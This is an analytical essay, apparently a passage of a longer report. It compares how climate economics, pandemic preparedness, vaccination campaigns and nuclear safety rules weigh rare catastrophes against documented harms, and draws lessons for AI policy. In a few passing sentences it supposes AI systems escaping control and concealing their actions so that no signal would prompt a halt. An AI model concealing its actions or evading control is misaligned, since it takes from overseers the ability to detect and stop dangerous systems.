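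In an invented example, a disaster that halves people's consumption causes a welfare loss of 4 units, and each further halving makes the loss four times as large, because losing a meal is worse for people who have few left. The table compares a very fat tail, in which each further halving is half as likely as the one before, with a thinner tail, in which it is a tenth as likely.

| Consumption left | Welfare loss | Chance, very fat tail | Expected loss | Chance, thinner tail | Expected loss |
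|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 1 in 100 | 0.04 | 1 in 100 | 0.04 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 1 in 200 | 0.08 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.016 |
| 1/8 | 64 | 1 in 400 | 0.16 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0064 |
| 1/16 | 256 | 1 in 800 | 0.32 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0026 |

With the very fat tail, each worse disaster adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, so the total grows without limit. With the thinner tail, the total approaches about 0.067, and an analyst who ignored the rows below the second would miss little.

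Weitzman thought climate change had a dangerously fat tail because nobody has observed how the planet behaves at extreme temperatures. Scientists have to estimate the shape of the distribution of possible outcomes from limited data, and their uncertainty about that shape raises the probability they should assign to extreme outcomes. He took the upper extremes of 22 studies of how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide, and added an allowance for the gases that warming would release from frozen soils. He estimated that if governments tightened their policies only gradually, there would be a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C of warming in about two centuries, and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

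Under Martin Weitzman's assumptions, the expected loss from climate change is infinite unless something limits it, a result known as the dismal theorem. He limited the loss by putting a finite value on avoiding the end of civilisation, much as governments do for a statistical life, but the recommended policy then depends heavily on that value. He concluded that climate policy should be more like buying insurance against catastrophe than balancing gradual costs and benefits.

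### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, agreed that tails can matter greatly but thought the theorem needed very strong assumptions. Its welfare formula treats zero consumption as infinitely bad. This is another example of fanaticism, since a society that accepted the formula would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision.

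He also thought the temperature figures were too high. Averaging the extremes of 22 studies overstates the tail, because studies with partly independent data narrow the range more together than any one does alone. He then looked for an upper limit in 400,000 years of temperatures and carbon dioxide levels recorded in Antarctic ice. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, a simple comparison of the two exaggerates how much the gas warms the planet. The result, roughly 12°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide, is therefore a safe upper limit. That is alarmingly high, but any upper limit cuts off the tail and makes the sum finite.

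Nordhaus then examined how often economies have collapsed. In data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, output per person fell by at least 15 percent in 11 percent of ten-year periods. His estimates of the tail imply that each further halving of output is 5 to 23 times less likely. In the invented example, the total stays finite if that factor is above 4. The evidence therefore supports Nordhaus, but only narrowly at the lower end of his range. It also comes from countries whose people could trade with, borrow from and flee to countries that had not collapsed, which would be impossible in a worldwide disaster.

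His most useful objection for AI is that the theorem leaves out policy. If no affordable measure could stop the worst asteroids, their enormous expected damage would be irrelevant to the decision. Spending on asteroid defense, like spending on AI safety, should be judged by how much of the risk it removes.

Nordhaus included "robotic enslavement" in his list of exotic tail events that deserve attention. If we count only people alive today, expected deaths from AI cannot be infinite, since no catastrophe can kill more than 8 billion people. The tail still matters, because on the AI specialists' forecasts in the 2022 tournament, extinction accounts for 240 million expected deaths, against about 72 million from lesser catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity. AI policy has nothing like the ice cores, a physical record that Nordhaus could use to put a ceiling on Weitzman's extremes.

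### Money for emissions and money for victims

Climate budgets cover cutting emissions, adapting to a warmer world, and helping people whom warming has already hurt, which negotiators call loss and damage. Spending on these three is very unequal. In The Climate Brink's *On the Gates climate memo*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimates that clean energy spending exceeded $2 trillion in 2024. At COP31, the UN climate conference in Turkey in November 2026, countries pledged $50.2 million to the Adaptation Fund, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31’s Adaptation Fund receives lackluster support from wealthy nations*. The United States, Britain, Canada, France, Italy and Australia pledged nothing. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned that even tripling adaptation funding would meet less than a third of vulnerable countries' needs, according to allAfrica's *COP31* (2026).

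Governments agreed in 2022 to create a Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage, after three decades of lobbying by developing countries. Down To Earth's *Global loss and damage fund may dry up by 2027* reports countries have pledged $822 million and paid $448 million, while campaigners put the need at $400 billion a year. Sibi Arasu (2026), in *UN climate fund promises $20 million for Nepal flood recovery*, counts 176 requests to the fund, totaling about $2.8 billion. In October the fund provisionally set aside its first money, about $20 million for Nepal, after floods there and in China killed more than 1,400 people. Nepal's government says it needs $4.7 billion to recover. Sonia Awale, in *Not the best climate for climate finance*, notes that the grant covers 0.4 percent of that and comes with conditions.

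Much of the $2 trillion bought power stations, cars and heating that people would have needed in some form anyway, so these figures exaggerate how far preventing disaster has taken money from victims. The fund is small mainly because nobody has to pay into it. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they also agreed that its article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation. At COP31 developing countries asked for stronger wording on rich countries' obligations. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Jinghann Hong, 2026) reports that the final text dropped even a reference to "adequate and predictable resources".

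People harmed by AI can more easily identify who should compensate them than victims of climate change can. Billions of people and thousands of companies contributed to the warming behind Nepal's floods, but Angela Lipps can name the police department that had her arrested, and a court can order it to pay. The climate fund suggests what would happen if governments replaced that legal duty to pay with a voluntary fund for AI's victims.

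### The Gates memo

In October 2025 Bill Gates, whose foundation funds health programmes in poor countries, published a memo for that year's climate conference, *Three tough truths about climate*. Gates (2025) called climate change a very important problem but said it would not lead to humanity's demise. He thought a "doomsday view" was diverting money from better ways to help the poor. He put deaths from excessive heat at about 500,000 a year, and deaths from malaria, tuberculosis and other health problems linked to poverty at about 8 million. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, had prevented 19 million deaths with $22 billion, a little over $1,000 per death prevented, but would have 25 percent less money over the next five years.

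Gates wanted to deal with disease and extreme weather "in proportion to the suffering they cause", but he also wanted to spend money where it does the most good. These rules differ because a disease can cause enormous suffering that no available treatment would reduce, and a minor one can be very cheap to prevent. His best evidence, the cost of saving a life with vaccines, supports the second rule.

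*There's More Than Meets the Eye in Bill Gates's Climate Memo* (Justin Worland, 2025) quotes Gates telling journalists he would let the world warm by another 0.1°C in exchange for eradicating malaria. The better choice isn't obvious, because rough estimates of the deaths on each side are similar. Malaria kills about 610,000 people a year, so eradicating it now would save about 45 million lives by 2100 if the toll stayed the same. Warming the planet by 0.1°C takes roughly 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2021 Daniel Bressler estimated one additional death by 2100 for every 4,434 tonnes, which implies about 50 million deaths. His estimate assumes about 4°C of warming by the end of the century, so the toll would be lower on the path now expected. Malaria deaths would probably fall anyway as countries grew richer.

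Most of the climate scientists who replied in public rejected the choice between climate action and fighting poverty and disease. Michael Mann (2025), writing in Nature, called the idea that climate action must come at the expense of health a "provable fallacy", because warming makes malaria and pandemics worse. At a discussion recorded in Covering Climate Now's *The Bill Gates Memo* (2025), Katharine Hayhoe said that Gates treated climate change as the last in a row of buckets, behind poverty and disease, when it was a hole in every bucket. She also thought he was refuting a claim scientists do not make, since she had never seen a scientific paper predicting human extinction from climate change in the next couple of centuries. Worland adds that the memo leaves out tipping points, beyond which damage may be irreversible. By contrast, Mike Hulme (2025), in *Three Tough Truths About Climate*,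 agreed with Gates that climate change is a real but relative risk and that global temperature is a poor target for policy.

The bucket metaphor shows that the problems are connected, but not which use of a dollar saves more lives. Hausfather argued more convincingly that most spending on cutting emissions happens inside rich and middle-income countries, and that a government that reduced this spending would be unlikely to send the savings to clinics in Malawi. He accepted that the trade-off is real for the small share of climate money spent in the poorest countries, and would put adaptation first there. He also defended cutting emissions as a hedge, since an expected 2.7°C of warming could turn out to be 3.7°C or more if the climate is more sensitive than scientists think.

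Closing a frontier AI testing programme would not by itself pay for bias investigations, just as cutting solar subsidies would not pay for vaccines. Gates's opening argument does not carry over to AI, because he could set aside human extinction only where scientists agree that warming will not cause it, and AI researchers disagree widely about extinction. The scientists' reply is also weaker for AI. Cutting carbon dioxide helps with both current floods and future extreme weather because it causes both, but the software behind a false fraud accusation has little to do with the systems that might one day escape control.

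### The epidemic that never came

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus resembling the one that killed about 50 million people in 1918. Tests suggested that up to 230 soldiers had caught it. In March President Gerald Ford announced a $135 million programme to vaccinate every American. His health officials reasoned that it was better to gamble with money than with lives, according to the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government in 1978.

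Vaccination began in October and reached about 45 million people in ten weeks. By December doctors had noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse, among vaccinated people, and officials suspended the programme. The swine flu never spread beyond Fort Dix. A later study by Lawrence Schonberger and colleagues identified 532 patients with the syndrome who had recently been vaccinated, roughly 30 of whom died. It estimated just under one additional case for every 100,000 vaccinations, or around 400 in all.

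Neustadt and Fineberg found that the experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic ranged from about 2 to 20 percent, but nobody gave the president these numbers. The health secretary wrote in a memo that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans, but gave no odds. A 2 percent chance of a million deaths is an expected toll of 20,000.

The 1976 US swine flu vaccination programme is harder to condemn on expected value than its reputation suggests. Suppose the vaccine would have protected 70 percent of the 45 million people who took it, about a fifth of the population. In a pandemic that killed a million, it would have saved roughly 140,000 lives. Compared with the 30 deaths attributed to the vaccine, vaccination was worth its risk if the chance of such a pandemic was above about one in 5,000, though this ignores paralysis, money and the damage to public trust. A better criticism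 is that officials committed to giving people the vaccine when they decided to make it. Russell Alexander, one of their advisers, had suggested stockpiling it until the virus appeared somewhere else. Supporters of immediate vaccination replied that flu would spread faster than doctors could vaccinate people. But the southern hemisphere's winter passed without an outbreak, and officials had set no point at which the absence of one would change the plan.

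In 1976, experts alarmed by swine flu harmed people to prevent a pandemic that did not happen, and sceptics of AI warnings can fairly cite the case. But one false alarm is weak evidence that the experts' odds were wrong, since a disaster with a 10 percent chance will fail to happen nine times out of ten. In 2009 a different swine flu did spread, and American government researchers estimated that it killed about 280,000 people worldwide in its first year.

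The AI policy equivalent of stockpiling a vaccine is to prepare the power to halt a dangerous model before anyone knows whether it will be needed. But a stockpile works only if there is a clear signal to use it. Doctors would have recognised a second outbreak of swine flu, whereas an AI system that concealed its actions might give no such signal. Health officials also monitored the vaccine's effects on people, while nobody similarly monitors AI safety projects to see whether they raise the risk they are meant to lower.

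### Pandemics against malaria and tuberculosis

Since Covid-19, health agencies have disagreed about how much to spend on the next pandemic while older diseases still kill people. In 2022 the World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that the world needed $31.1 billion a year for pandemic preparedness, including $10.5 billion of new international funding. Malaria programmes received about $3.9 billion from all sources in 2024, less than half of the WHO's target. Malaria killed about 610,000 people that year and tuberculosis about 1.23 million.

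REPPARE, a project at the University of Leeds led by Garrett Wallace Brown and David Bell, has criticised this request. In 2024 it argued that the evidence cited by the WHO, the World Bank and the G20 group of large economies did not show a rapid rise in pandemic risk, because much of the recorded increase in outbreaks could reflect better tests and reporting. It also argued that the cost estimates rested on weak data and that the money might do more good against diseases that kill every year. The project has received funding from the Brownstone Institute, an American organisation that opposed Covid lockdowns. This is a reason to check its argument carefully, but anyone can compare its claim about outbreaks with the records.

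The comparison depends on how severe the pandemic is. A pandemic like Covid-19, which caused 14.9 million excess deaths in two years, would average about 150,000 deaths a year if it came once a century, a twelfth of the combined toll from malaria and tuberculosis. A repeat of the 1918 pandemic, which Christopher Murray and colleagues estimated would kill 62 million people, would average 620,000 deaths a year at the same frequency, about the same as malaria. A 2021 study by Marco Marani and colleagues, using records of epidemics over four centuries, found that the chance of an epidemic falls only slowly as its size increases. The average therefore depends heavily on the rarest events, as it does in Weitzman's argument.

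Even a correct average would not determine how to divide the budget, which depends on how many deaths each programme would prevent. Bednets have been tested in trials, but the value of preparedness is harder to measure. Some preparedness work is useful even without a pandemic, since a laboratory that can detect a new virus can also diagnose tuberculosis.

REPPARE's objection about outbreak records applies equally to AI incident databases. But health officials have a list of past pandemics, so they can argue about whether a Covid-like event comes every 50 or every 100 years. People who argue about AI catastrophe have no list of past cases.

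### How rare a deadly accident must be

Nuclear and chemical safety officials have gone furthest in writing down how to trade frequency against size. Many such rules have the form

*F*(*N*) ≤ *C* ÷ *N*^*a*

where *F*(*N*) is the yearly chance of an accident that kills at least *N* people, *C* sets how strict the rule is, and *a* sets how much more it demands as accidents get deadlier. If *a* is 1, the rule is neutral, in that an accident ten times deadlier must be ten times rarer. Dutch rules for nuclear plants set *a* at 2. They allow an accident that immediately kills ten or more people outside the plant at most once in 100,000 years, and the permitted chance falls with the square of the number killed.

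| Deaths in one accident | Squared rule (Dutch) | Neutral rule with the same starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | once in 100,000 years | once in 100,000 years |
| 100 or more | once in 10 million years | once in 1 million years |
| 1,000 or more | once in 1 billion years | once in 10 million years |

The squared rule requires an accident that kills 1,000 people to be ten thousand times rarer than one that kills 10, while the neutral rule requires it to be a hundred times rarer. Multiplying deaths by frequency gives about one expected death in 10,000 years in every row of the neutral column. Under the squared rule, the figure falls to one in a million years for the largest accidents. The Dutch rule therefore treats a thousand deaths in one accident as much worse than a thousand deaths in separate ones.

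British safety officials chose a neutral approach. In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive said that an accident killing 50 or more people was intolerable if it was likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Analysts usually extend this limit to accidents of other sizes with *a* at 1. The American nuclear regulator instead compares the risk of disaster with ordinary risks. Since 1986 its goal has been that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to either the risk of accidental death or the risk of dying of cancer that people living near a plant already face.

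These limits would forbid advanced AI if they were extended to human extinction. For an event that kills 8 billion people, even the neutral rule in the table allows a frequency of only once in 80 trillion years. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is roughly one in 20,000 a year, about four billion times the limit. No test could show that a system met such a standard, so the calculation gives little practical guidance. Governments have never applied it to their nuclear weapons, whose risk is far above it. The more transferable idea is that a regulator should state in advance how the required safety evidence grows with the size of the possible harm. At present, developers mostly decide this for themselves.

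### Coal and reactors

Strict limits meant to prevent rare disasters can cause deaths when people switch to something that kills more routinely. Coal-fired power kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, according to estimates collected by Our World in Data. Nuclear power kills about 0.03, counting deaths linked to the Fukushima evacuation and a low estimate of deaths from Chernobyl. A 2006 study by Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues predicted that Chernobyl would cause about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065. Adding the roughly 2,300 Fukushima evacuation deaths and dividing by the roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours that reactors have produced gives about 0.18 deaths per terawatt-hour, still less than a hundredth of coal's rate.

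After Fukushima, Germany decided to close its reactors and replaced much of their output with coal. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that the additional pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. Because these deaths were statistical, no family could prove that a particular power station had killed a relative, whereas a reactor accident would have been obvious to everyone.

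The nuclear case is the best historical support for people who fear that concern about catastrophe can make things worse. It does not show that documented harms should always come first, because the comparison depends on decades of reactor operation and on two technologies that both supply electricity. No equivalent comparison exists for AI, because nobody can say how many people would die if a year of slower AI development delayed new medicines, and there is no measured rate of AI disasters to compare with those deaths.

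### Test victims and the ban on nuclear weapons

In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 2021. It bans making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It also requires member states to give medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to people in their territory harmed by nuclear use or testing, and to clean up contaminated land. Kazakhstan and Kiribati have led the work on helping victims under the treaty. The Soviet Union exploded 456 devices at one site in what is now Kazakhstan, and Britain and the United States tested weapons on islands that now belong to Kiribati.

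The negotiators of the nuclear weapons ban did not have to rank preventing nuclear war against helping victims. Giving up weapons costs nothing to states that have none, so prevention did not compete with victims for money. Testimony from survivors of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the test sites was also some of the strongest evidence for the ban, because it described on a small scale what a nuclear war would do to everyone.

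The treaty's weakness is that no nuclear-armed state has joined, including those that carried out the tests. More than 70 other states have joined, but the duty to help victims falls first on the countries where they live. In March 2025 members were still discussing a trust fund for this. Americans harmed by tests have done better under a domestic law. Congress began compensating them in 1990, and the programme paid out more than $2.6 billion before it lapsed in 2024. Congress revived it with larger payments in 2025.

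An AI treaty could combine the two aims in the same way, and the victims of present systems might be its most persuasive advocates. The United States and China would have to sign it for the ban to have much effect. Compensation would probably still depend on national courts and legislatures.

### Records, models and regulators

Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown by multiplying the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators, which manufacturers and operators have measured. They can then correct the estimate using operating experience. Five reactors at large power stations have suffered severe core damage (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, worse than the American objective of one per 10,000. Several of the reactors were old designs, but the record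 still gives regulators a reason to doubt estimates that seem too low.

AI developers can measure how often a model behaves badly in a test, but they cannot use such measurements to calculate the chance of a catastrophe, because there is no accepted model of how the failures would lead to one. People can agree on a model and still disagree on policy. The 18 climate models that Nordhaus cited gave an average warming of 3.2°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, with fairly modest differences between them, yet he and Weitzman disagreed about the tail, the small chance of much greater warming. Because both men worked from the same UN assessment of climate science, Nordhaus could identify the exact step of Weitzman's estimate that he rejected. Joe Carlsmith's division of the path to an AI catastrophe into six steps also lets critics identify the step they reject, but it relies on opinions instead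 of measurements.

Nuclear regulators can refuse a licence or shut down a reactor, and the American regulator keeps inspectors at every operating plant. They took a long time to become independent. Until 1975 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split the two jobs partly because critics thought the agency favoured promotion. Until after the Fukushima disaster, Japan kept its nuclear regulator inside the ministry that promoted the industry. A parliamentary investigation concluded in 2012 that the regulator had given in to the companies it supervised and that the disaster could have been prevented.

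The three main AI bills before Congress would each put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which is also responsible for promoting American industry. That may be the quickest way to create a regulator, and the department already has staff who test advanced models. If the nuclear example is a guide, lawmakers should give the regulator its own budget and a head whom the department cannot fire for blocking a profitable model.
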